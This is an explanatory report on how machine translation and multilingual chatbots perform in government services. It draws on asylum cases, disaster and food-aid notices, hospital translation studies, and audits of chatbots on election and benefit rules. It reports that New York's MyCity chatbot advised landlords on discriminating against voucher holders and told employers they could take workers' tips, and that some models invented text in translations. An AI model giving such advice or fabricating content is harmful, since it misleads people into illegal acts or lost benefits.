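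The same year, Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported on a Brazilian man, identified by the pseudonym Carlos, who had fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read, so he prepared his asylum papers by speaking into a translation app on a tablet. According to Samara Zuza, another translator with Respond Crisis Translation, the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and its sentences were reversed.

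Zuza thinks his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected because of these mistakes. The authorities released him in May 2020, after the two started working together, which fits her explanation. But immigration authorities and courts released many detainees that spring as COVID-19 spread through detention centres, so the pandemic may also explain his release. The decisions in his case might show which explanation is right, but Context does not quote them.

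Carlos couldn't catch the errors because he couldn't read the English, or a Portuguese transcript of his speech if the app showed him one. A government chatbot that takes spoken answers and fills in a form would put someone like him in the same position. America.gov already accepts spoken questions and is due to let users complete applications there in 2027.

Translation tools sometimes stop working rather than mistranslate. Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, described lawyers whose translation app kept breaking down while they worked on a woman's account of domestic abuse. The lawyers ran out of time and missed a crucial detail.

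Both outlets also report a figure of 40%, but neither figure is an error rate for asylum cases. Context reports one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This estimate includes problems of any size and covers only his caseload, which is likely to contain more bad translations than a random sample would, since people often look for a crisis translator after something has gone wrong. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, who works on Afghan languages for the same network, predicts that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong in a hypothetical system that relied on machines.

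Yaseen's account of the errors is more useful, because a tester could turn each one into a test question. The tools he tested could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or certain military ranks. An Afghan who served alongside American forces may need those words to explain why the Taliban would want to harm him.

### When officials do the translating

Officials also use these tools. ProPublica reported in 2019 that US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting people's social media accounts. Context says these people were applying as refugees, while Rest of World says they were applying for asylum. An officer may hold a mistranslated joke or prayer against an applicant who never sees the translation and so can't correct it. Neither Context nor Rest of World names anyone who lost a case this way, but an applicant who did might never learn that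 a mistranslation was the reason.

In October 2017, Israeli police in the occupied West Bank arrested a Palestinian building worker because Facebook's software had mistranslated his post. He had posted a photograph with the Arabic for "good morning", which the software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him within hours, once they discovered the mistake. They confirmed both the arrest and the reason for it, so the consequence of the mistranslation is unusually well established.

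It is unclear how much American immigration agencies depend on machine translation. Rest of World found that three large translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise machine translation, though each agency decides whether to use it. The Department of Justice and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not answer Context's questions. Google told Context that each of the 133 languages it then supported met a high standard. OpenAI pointed to its policy, which at the time barred using its models for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum.

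### Disaster aid, food aid and unemployment insurance

After a storm flooded much of western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid a California company to translate instructions on applying for aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq, two Alaska Native languages. The translations that residents received were nonsense. One passage was about going hunting early in the morning, and another described the reader's husband as a skinny polar bear. A linguist traced much of the wording to a collection of texts that a researcher recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s.

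FEMA dismissed the translation company, which promised to return its fee. The agency said that the translations had caused no delays and that people could also apply in person or by phone. FEMA had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because anyone who read Yup'ik could tell at once that something was wrong and ask for help. The company seems to have copied text rather than used machine translation. The case still resembles a chatbot deployment in that FEMA distributed unchecked text in a language its staff could not read.

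A subtler error in food aid could go unnoticed for years because few people complain about language access. SNAP serves about 40 million people a month. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees it, told the Commission that it received 775 complaints about the programme between 2019 and 2024, of which only four concerned language access. The Commission calls the low number a positive sign for earlier language services, but adds that people with limited English may find it hard to complain or may not know their rights.

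The caution deserves more weight than the praise. In a survey the department commissioned in 2023, 94% of the 49 SNAP agencies that replied said they translated application forms, but only 71% translated complaint forms. In some states, then, a person can apply for food aid in her own language but has to complain in English. Fifteen agencies translated documents only into Spanish. Someone who gets a fluent but wrong translation also doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

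Translation errors in unemployment insurance can be hard to detect from the records. States ask claimants to confirm every week or two that they were able and available to work. Suppose a translation turns "Were you available for work?" into "Was work available for you?" An unemployed woman truthfully answers no, and the state stops her payments. Its records then show that she said she was unavailable and that the decision followed the rules, so someone has to read the question she saw to find the error.

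Federal officials are now less likely to look for such failures. The Department of Agriculture used to assess states' language plans every year, but it told the Commission in August 2025 that it had paused those reviews until the Justice Department finished its new guidance. It also said it now judges the plans by legal compliance, efficiency and "service delivery in English".

### Canada's tool for its own staff

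Canada built its translation tool, GCtranslate, with resources that few agencies elsewhere could match. English and French both have vast amounts of text, and the federal government employs about 1,300 people to translate between languages, according to Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*. They report that the government's Translation Bureau hurried to develop the tool after learning that public servants were putting potentially sensitive material into free online services. An official explained in a Government of Canada presentation that GCtranslate was trained on the Bureau's own archive of bilingual documents.

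Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that includes the Bureau, launched an early version of GCtranslate in June 2025. The tool translated more than 60 million words in three months, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), which lists six departments and agencies with access by September 2025. In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced its extension to the whole government. Federal institutions must use it as their default AI translation tool under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*.

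Professional translators could not have checked all this output. At 1,000 words an hour, checking those 60 million words would have taken about 120 people working full time for the three months, or nearly a tenth of the government's translators, for one department alone.

The Canadian government tries to steer staff towards using machine translation for text in which mistakes matter little. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* lists informal emails, meeting invitations, personal notes and internal meeting minutes as suitable. Its examples do not include web pages or health and safety advisories. It also warns of errors such as translating "bin" as *poubelle* (rubbish bin) when the word refers to a file bin or a colleague named Bin. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells employees to review the output carefully. It strongly recommends consulting the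 Translation Bureau where a mistake could affect safety or public services, and says that a translator can usually revise a text within one business day.

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported a large number of errors in GCtranslate's first six months. It matters when those six months began, because the tool launched first in one department, then in six, then across the government. The total also depends on who counted the errors, since employees may not notice or report every mistake, and translators checking a sample would find only the errors in the texts they chose.

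The amount of text matters most when judging an error count. A thousand errors in 60 million words is about one every 200 pages, which would be very good, while a thousand in 100,000 words is about three per page. A missing accent and a reversed safety warning might also each count as one error. A report of many mistakes therefore confirms, on its own, only that the tool is fallible, which the government had already told its staff.

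The Bureau's translators are the safeguard for anything important, and there may soon be fewer of them. A federal union protested against cuts to the Bureau in October, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The union has members' jobs to defend, but a smaller Bureau would probably struggle to keep revising texts within a day as use of the tool grows.

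Canadian public servants have an advantage over most users of government chatbots, because many read both English and French and those who don't can often ask a colleague. A Tamil speaker at home with a chatbot's answer about her pension has no second language to check it in and no colleague to ask.

### How common the practice is

Individual cases give little idea of how many officials use machine translation with the public. Surveys give a better estimate, but they don't measure whether the translations were correct.

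In a survey of British public-service workers, 828 people said they had used machine translation at work, many of them for serious matters. Nurses and doctors took medical histories with it, pharmacy staff explained doses, and police officers told people that they were under arrest. Twenty-one respondents mentioned using it to obtain someone's consent, although they weren't asked about consent. England's health service advises its staff to avoid machine translation.

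The respondents were generally very satisfied, and none described a death or a similar disaster. This is somewhat reassuring, because constant failures would presumably have annoyed them. But most didn't speak the languages they needed. One trainee psychologist, who knew some French, used machine translation for letters to patients and often needed Vietnamese and Polish. If a letter was wrong, the psychologist could not have seen the mistake, and a confused patient might not have turned up.

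American food-aid offices often rely on informal interpreters. In the 2023 survey, 47% of SNAP agencies said they sometimes or usually communicated through an applicant's friends or family, and 35% said they used children at least rarely. A quarter did not check whether their interpreters and translators were qualified. Staff in Massachusetts told researchers that even a telephone interpreter might choose a word that did not match the meaning of the SNAP term. Translating "household" as *familia* causes the same problem.

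People without a translation app often rely on a relative or a child, and sometimes have no help at all. Tran told the Commission about a Mandarin speaker who arrived for an ultrasound and received a handwritten note telling her to come back with a translator. She took more time off work and returned weeks later with her daughter, who knew little medical vocabulary. Reports of failed machine translations rarely compare them with these alternatives. An agency that switches off its Mandarin chatbot because of such reports, without hiring anyone who speaks Mandarin, may leave people worse off.

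To collect its own data on websites, the Commission grouped counties by how urban they were, how many residents had limited English and how fast their foreign-born population had changed, then randomly selected 80. It examined the websites of those counties and of 153 hospitals in or near them, as well as the SNAP websites of the 31 states containing the counties. Researchers recorded whether each site had built-in translations or a link to a service such as Google Translate. Because the two can look alike, they visited every site twice, once with a pop-up blocker and once without.

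About 13% of the state SNAP sites had built-in translation, another 13% had no translation, and the remaining sites, roughly three-quarters or about 23 states, linked to machine translation. The Spanish or Vietnamese text that the software produces for those sites can change when the software company updates its model, even if nobody at the agency has edited the page.

The Commission did not check whether any of the translations were accurate. It also could not rule out that agencies had used software to produce the built-in ones, so even the better-looking 13% may include unreviewed machine translations. The review therefore measures only how many people might encounter an error like Virginia's.

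The Commission also surveyed community organisations that serve people with limited English, and analysed their written answers to open questions. These organisations hear about problems that never reach an agency. But they mostly meet people who needed help, so their answers are a better guide to what kinds of failure happen than to how often failures happen.

Some failures come from answering in the wrong language. Many farm workers in California come from indigenous communities in Mexico, and officials often assume that they speak Spanish. Some speak only Mixteco, which has more than 50 variants, and speakers of one variant often cannot understand another. Even a perfect Spanish answer is useless to people who speak only Mixteco, and no measure of translation quality would reveal the problem.

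### Why the worst service can leave the fewest reports

An agency with no reports of errors in a language might conclude that the chatbot works well in it. Simple arithmetic shows why that is unsafe. The number of reports to expect is

answers given × share severely wrong × share of those that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in Spanish and 2%, or 2,000, are severely wrong. If users notice one in 20 of these errors and report one in ten of those they notice, the agency receives ten reports. Suppose the chatbot also gives 5,000 answers in Khmer and 10%, or 500, are severely wrong. Khmer speakers have fewer official pages to check answers against and fewer bilingual staff to ask, so they might notice one in 100 errors and report one in 20 of those. The agency should then expect an average of 0.25 reports. If reports arrive independently,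 there is a 78% chance that it receives none, even though the Khmer answers are five times as likely as the Spanish ones to be severely wrong.

These figures are invented, but the real cases follow the same pattern. Each error was noticed because someone who knew the language came across the text. Virginia's mistake was on a public website, and FEMA's reached whole communities of readers. Rest of World reports that in April 2023 the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto so garbled that native speakers mocked it, and the embassy took it down. It is unclear whether a person or a program wrote the message. The two asylum seekers had no such audience, and the errors in their cases came to light because each of them found a translator. Applicants who did not find one are missing from the record.

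An asylum form at least passes through a court, but only one person reads a chatbot's answer, usually someone who went to the chatbot because she couldn't read the English. Fluent wording makes her less likely to suspect a mistake. "Not necessary" was good Spanish and could have misled anyone, unlike the Alaskan translations, which were probably too poor to mislead readers.

Nearly all these cases involve translation tools, and several date from 2020 and 2021. Today's language models translate better than the software Carlos used, though how much better depends heavily on the language. Unlike a translated web page, a chatbot can ask which meaning a person intended. But it can also get the rule wrong before translating anything, and comparing two texts is not enough to find that error. In Virginia, a bilingual reader could find the error by comparing the English and Spanish pages. When a multilingual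 model writes its answer directly in Spanish, there is no English version to compare, so the reader has to know what the rule says.

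## Measured accuracy of machine translation in public-service texts

Researchers estimate how often machine translation goes wrong by asking bilingual judges whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original. Most of these studies use discharge instructions from American hospitals. Like benefits notices, these are short and personal, and they depend on dates, conditions and technical terms. But nobody seems to have published a comparable study of benefits notices or immigration forms, so error rates for those could be higher or lower.

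### Two early tests

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested 20 phrases that emergency staff in Los Angeles often write for departing patients. Twenty volunteers, who between them were native speakers of seven languages and did not work in health care or translation, read Google's versions and explained in English what they meant. The translations were judged to have kept the meaning 94% of the time for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation advised taking an "anti-tank missile" for pain, where the English recommended ibuprofen.

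The Armenian figure is very uncertain, because only two people judged the 20 phrases. The margin of error runs from 38% to 71%. The volunteers had also lived in the United States for 23 years on average, so they may have guessed meanings that a newcomer would miss. Still, they were about as strict as professionals. In a 2019 study that Taira and colleagues cite, professional translators found errors in 8% of Spanish and 19% of Chinese translations, while the volunteers found errors in 6% and 18%.

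*A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (Rao, McGee and Seideman, 2024) found that ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in some languages but not in others. Both tools translated two handouts from a children's urology clinic, totaling 132 sentences, in May 2023. One professional translator per language marked the errors.

| Language | Sentences wrong, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Sentences wrong, Google Translate |
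|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.8% | 18.1% |
| Vietnamese | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Russian | 35.6% | 41.6% |

These rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones, because the translators also counted clumsy phrasing and, in one case, clinic hours written on the 24-hour clock. Nearly half of Google Translate's errors affected how the text flowed, while ChatGPT's were more often errors of meaning. In both Russian and Vietnamese, ChatGPT replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision handout with a made-up one, which Google Translate never did.

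### How far the gap has closed

By the end of 2024, machine translation into Spanish was close to professional quality, while Armenian and Somali were still far behind.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 real instructions into Spanish. Two doctors and two certified interpreters rated the translations, and the average score on every measure was between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team decided it was one of several acceptable terms. The researchers had refined their prompt on earlier batches, so a less careful prompt might produce worse translations.

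In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o translations of 20 texts from a children's hospital into six languages. The 42 judges, who were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, did not know which translations came from the model. For overall quality in Armenian, they gave GPT-4o 2.4 out of 5 and professional translators 3.6. The model also did badly in Somali and generally fell short of the professionals in Chinese and Arabic, but it matched them in Spanish and Bengali. Bengali has relatively little digital text for its number of speakers, so an agency that guessed translation quality from the amount of text available would have got Bengali wrong.

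Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. Their hospital, Seattle Children's, had preferred it to a language model, partly because of concern that a language model would invent things. The team split 34 real discharge instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators then scored the machine and human translations without knowing which was which. On the severity scale, a score of 3 or below meant an error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

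| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The hospital also tried to improve the system using 1,917 of its own translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small trial, only the Vietnamese translations got better. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali, where improvement was most needed.

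Results for the same language can differ widely between studies. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that GPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, GPT-4 got about 89% right and Google about 80%, according to the review *Beyond translation* (2026). Kong's team saw potential for harm in at most 6% of instructions, while the Seattle translators found errors that could affect care in 88% of the machine-translated Chinese instructions. The studies used different tools and texts, but they probably also used different thresholds for harm, since the Seattle translators faulted 59% of the professionally translated Chinese instructions too. Comparisons between languages or tools are therefore safer within one study than across several.

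Tests from 2026 still show a wide gap between languages. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients and read them aloud to Google Translate, including the "ums". A clinician judged 14% of the translated passages clinically wrong in Spanish and Vietnamese, and 43% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The clinician worked from back-translations, so some errors may have come from the translation back into English. The figures for single languages are rough because there were only 14 passages per language.

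The broadest evidence on newer language models comes from automatic scoring, in which a computer compares each translation with a human one. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) scored translations of pandemic information in 36 languages. More than half of the languages in their test set had no commercial translation system in 2020. At least one system now covers each of the 36, though quality has not kept pace. GPT-5.4 and the other language models did well in widely used languages but mostly trailed dedicated translation systems in low-resource ones. When GPT-5.4 was asked for Kurmanji, its output was entirely in Sorani, another Kurdish language.

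Translation systems can also get worse. Microsoft's translations out of English scored lower in 2025 than in 2023 for almost every language, then mostly recovered in 2026. An agency that tested only the 2023 version would have missed the decline.

### Why a good average can hide severe errors

In the Seattle study, the machine's Chinese translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, a measure of how accurately and completely they conveyed the content. Even so, 52% of the sections had an error that could affect a patient's care. A single wrong word can cause such an error in a section that is otherwise mostly right. In one example, the original told parents to check the position of a feeding tube, but the translation told them to check a "test tube".

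Feinberg's team recorded the same kind of error when a doctor's instruction for "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". The loss of "even" turned a daily instruction into a condition.

The same slip could cause someone to lose a benefit. Suppose a ten-sentence notice includes this one: "You must renew by 10 March, even if you have not received a letter." A correct Spanish translation is *Debe renovar a más tardar el 10 de marzo, incluso si no ha recibido una carta.* If the software drops *incluso* ("even"), the other fifteen words remain and the sentence is still good Spanish, but it now means that people must renew if they have not received a letter. A woman who has received one may conclude that she doesn't need to renew, and lose her food aid.

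A judge might give that sentence 1 out of 5 and the other nine sentences 5 each. The average is

(9 × 5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 10 = 4.6

If a rival system translated all ten sentences clumsily but correctly and earned 4 for each, its average would be 4.0. The system that makes people miss the deadline has a higher average, so an agency would pick the clumsy one only if it counted severe errors instead of comparing averages.

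In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), professional translators graded machine translations of four discharge instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. But the translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's.

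That clean record is encouraging but covers only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 clean ones. Severe errors are usually much rarer than small ones, so measuring their rate takes far more text than estimating an average.

The risk of a severe error also grows with the length of a document. In the Seattle study, 7% of the sections machine-translated into Spanish contained a severe error, compared with 24% of the complete instructions, because each instruction had several sections. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot five questions is more likely to get a bad answer than a person who asks one.

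Averages are still useful for spotting a system that is poor throughout. The machine translations into Somali averaged 2.59 for adequacy, and that score alone is enough to rule them out.

### Interpreters, relatives and no help at all

An agency also has to compare machine translation with what people would get without it. The best alternative is a professional, but professionals make mistakes too. In Seattle they made errors that could affect care in 7% to 20% of sections, depending on the language. In Feinberg's test of speech, qualified interpreters got 4.8% of passages clinically wrong, against 33.3% for Google Translate. The Amharic interpreter was responsible for three of the four passages that interpreters got wrong, so an agency can't assume that every professional is equally reliable.

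Many people rely on a relative instead. Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, analysed recordings of 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a Californian clinic. Untrained interpreters, nearly all of them the patients' adult children, were inaccurate in 54% of the coded stretches of speech, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. The untrained interpreters often left things out or answered the doctor's question without putting it to the patient. Only five visits had an untrained interpreter, so the 54% is a rough figure.

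Most of the errors were minor, but about 7% had moderate or high clinical significance. In one, a doctor said the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. The change raised the possible daily dose of paracetamol from 4 grams to 6, which could damage the liver.

A 2012 study by Glenn Flores and colleagues examined how serious interpreting errors were in 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. According to the review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, 12% of the errors by professional interpreters could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% of those by untrained interpreters and 20% of those in visits with no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the share was 2%. By this measure, using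 an untrained interpreter was no safer than having none. These figures are shares of errors, not of everything people said, so they don't show how much the patients understood and aren't directly comparable with a machine's error rate.

Patients often get no language help. Wu's team cites a study that found only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites another study, with data from 2013, that found 35% of American hospitals provided no language services.

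None of these studies graded a machine and an untrained relative on the same material, so comparing them takes some guesswork. For a written notice in Spanish, a good machine translation is probably better than a relative's hurried summary, and much better than an English letter the person cannot read. For Somali, the Seattle system might be worse than the English letter, because someone who cannot read the letter knows she needs help but may follow a wrong instruction in a translation.

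A slower option for rare languages, recommended by Taira's team, is to give patients their personal instructions in English and have an interpreter explain them aloud. A language-access expert told the Commission that companies offer telephone interpreting in more than 350 languages at any hour. Another witness said staff sometimes avoid it because dialling in and waiting for an interpreter takes too long.

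For text that can wait a few minutes, a professional can correct a machine's draft. Brewster's team also tested this, and the judges rated the corrected drafts overall as highly as professional translations, or higher, in all six languages. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, against 16.8 for translating from scratch. In Armenian, where the drafts were poor, correction saved less than two minutes. In Somali, the drafts were also poor, but correction took only 3.9 minutes, and linguists rated the results below the professional translations for completeness and fluency. The linguist who corrected the Somali drafts may have left in some of the machine's errors.

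### From translating a text to answering a question

These results apply most directly to a chatbot that translates its answers from English. The sections in the Seattle study were about as long as a short chatbot answer, so a chatbot that used the same Somali translator on similar text would give nearly every user an answer with a severe error, even if its English answers were perfect.

When a chatbot composes its own answer, the hardest part is working out what to say, and translation studies don't test this. *The quality and safety of using generative AI* reports potentially harmful problems in 18% of the English discharge instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote from 100 hospital records. Some of the instructions contained invented information, and 3% added new medications. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but even a perfect translation score cannot rule out such errors.

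The studies with human judges also test only translation out of English, but a chatbot has to understand the user's question as well. Questions may be easier to handle than answers, because the automatic scores that Bansal's team collected were higher for translation into English than out of it for nearly every language. But the team's test sentences came mostly from Wikipedia and medical articles, while someone asking about her rent subsidy on a phone may misspell words, mix two languages or leave out the name of the programme.

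In some ways a chatbot could do better than these figures suggest. A translator has to work from the hospital's text, including its abbreviations and jargon, while a chatbot can choose short sentences and plain words, and explain terms the user didn't understand. A test of single translations cannot measure whether it does this equally well in Spanish and in Somali.

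## Tests of chatbots on public-service questions

Chatbots still answer worse in Spanish than in English, even though machine translation into Spanish is now close to professional quality. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found that six commercial chatbots answered 71% of voters' questions correctly and completely in English, but only 55% of the same questions in Spanish. Their study is an audit, in which researchers put citizens' questions to a chatbot and check the answers against the official rules. An audit can reveal when a chatbot translates well but finds the wrong rule or leaves out part of it. Few published audits compare languages, and most of those compare only English and Spanish.

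### Food-aid chatbots in English and Spanish

A team at Rutgers University has come closest to comparing government chatbots across languages. Its study, released in August 2026, combines a review of official SNAP websites, interviews in New Jersey, and a prototype chatbot that answers in English and Spanish.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites’ Chatbot Services* (2024) reviewed 56 state and territory SNAP websites. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those, in Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts, worked in Spanish. California and Texas, which have the most Spanish speakers, had no chatbot.

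Some Spanish versions did as well as the English ones. Others could not tell a question about when to do something from one about how to do it, and responded to the word "SNAP" with links to pages in English. One Spanish version did not recognise "SNAP" at all. The English versions were not good either, since most of the chatbots misunderstood detailed questions and replied with a general message about the programme. Only Montana's could give users a first indication of whether they qualified.

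These mistakes are typical of older chatbots that match keywords, and the team had finished its review by November 2024. A chatbot built on a current language model would almost certainly recognise "SNAP", and the greater danger now is a fluent but wrong answer. The review describes what the chatbots did but does not score them, so it gives no error rate for either language.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (2025) describes a prototype chatbot that searches the text of the state's SNAP site and uses an OpenAI model to answer from it in the language of the question, with vocabulary that a 13-year-old should understand. The prototype was meant to fill a gap, because the site had no chatbot and was written only in English, with a link to Google's translation service. The team also interviewed people in New Jersey about what a chatbot should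 do, which languages it needed and when it should pass a user to a person.

The team can trace each answer to specific wording on the state's site, but that wording is in English, so a Spanish speaker may be unable to check the answer herself. The researchers tested the prototype for accuracy, readability and equal performance in the two languages. Rutgers' announcement of the results gives no scores, so it doesn't show that the Spanish answers were as good as the English ones. The announcement recommends a limited pilot, with quality checks by people who know both languages.

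### New York's MyCity chatbot

Journalists have also tested government chatbots, and their tests have affected public debate more than they have changed the chatbots. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, mainly to help small businesses. In early 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY asked it about the city's rules. It advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*. Both practices are illegal in New York.

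After the first story appeared on March 29, readers asked the chatbot their own questions about work and housing, and it kept encouraging illegal behaviour, THE CITY (2024) reported. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) notes that the site now told visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", although the service explains the law to businesses.

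Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and decided within weeks to end the chatbot, citing a cost of around half a million dollars. The city had not yet set a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), though VICE described it as already gone.

The journalists chose questions on which the law was clear and a wrong answer could do damage. A few wrong answers to such questions are enough to show that a chatbot is unfit to advise landlords and employers, though they can't show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. The English answers can also be wrong, so anyone testing a second language has to compare the answers in that language with the rules, not with the chatbot's English answers.

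### Six commercial chatbots on election rules

De la Fuente and her co-authors work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They tested commercial products, not government chatbots, using the versions that companies offer free by default, with web search switched on. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. They put all 20 to six chatbots in both languages in June 2026, which gives

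10 states × 20 questions × 6 chatbots × 2 languages = 2,400 answers

Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write down what a voter would need to know for each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. A language model looked for omissions and errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts then graded each answer as complete and correct, correct but missing something that might lead a voter to make a mistake, outdated, or wrong in some other way. The analysts also reread, side by side, 300 answers where the grades differed most between the languages, to check that they had not simply graded the Spanish answers more harshly.

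This table shows how many of the ordinary questions each chatbot answered correctly and completely.

| Chatbot model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The bottom four were within about five points of each other in English but about 18 points apart in Spanish. An agency that chose among them using an English test could easily pick one of the worst for its Spanish-speaking users.

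Most of the decline came from omissions. About 27% of Spanish answers were correct but incomplete, compared with 16% of English ones, while 18% of Spanish answers and 12% of English ones were outdated or wrong. The chatbots did especially badly on *¿Puedo votar por correo?* ("Can I vote by mail?"), which they answered completely 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% in English. Literal translation also sometimes blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

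The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain what they left out. The omissions may be partly because the chatbots sometimes answered without searching the web. When answers to ordinary questions cited no source, they were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links. If much of the gap arises because chatbots don't search, a government chatbot that always retrieves official documents should have a smaller gap. But de la Fuente and colleagues do not calculate how much of the gap is due to not searching.

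Some errors had little to do with language. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot merely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. All six chatbots still gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages.

The language gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions. The chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, probably because journalists have debunked many such claims at length. But they directed people to official sources less often in Spanish (69%) than in English (81%).

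The researchers asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. GPT-5.5's gap is 11 answers out of 150, so some of it could be chance. The figures for Meta's chatbot are not strictly comparable with the rest, because the researchers had to question it by hand. They also picked states with recent changes or disputes over election rules, which probably made every chatbot look worse than it would nationally.

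It is hard to say whether government chatbots would do better. They can restrict their search to current official pages, which should prevent some of the outdated answers. But elections get far more public explanation than most government business, and the researchers warn that chatbots may do worse on less visible subjects. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested web-based chatbots on questions about SNAP and Medicaid. The results were mixed, and the chatbots often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone.

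The Institute doubts that general progress in AI will close the gap, since the chatbots mostly gave the right core information in Spanish but left out details. Its own results are less clear, because the best model in English also had the smallest gap, but the second best had one of the largest. An earlier test of five models by Proof News and Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking outlet, also found that answers were worse in Spanish. Latin Times reports that more than half of the Spanish answers about the 2024 election contained wrong information, compared with 43% of the English ones.

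### English-only tests and the missing Welsh one

Britain has tested chatbots on far more questions about public services, but in English. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) present CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. They collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the government's website, and had a language model write questions that the pages could answer. They based the style of the questions on online forum posts to make them sound natural, and gave each question an imaginary asker with an age, education, income and home region.

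The researchers tested 11 models without access to the website, so the scores reflect what the models had learned in training. Another language model broke each answer into single claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer. The score combines two quantities:

- precision, the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports;
- recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, with a maximum of 1.

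Suppose the expected answer contains ten facts and a model makes 12 claims, of which eight are supported. Precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The score is

(2 × 0.67 × 0.8) ÷ (0.67 + 0.8) ≈ 0.73

A model can't get a high score by saying one true thing and stopping, or by burying the right facts among unsupported ones.

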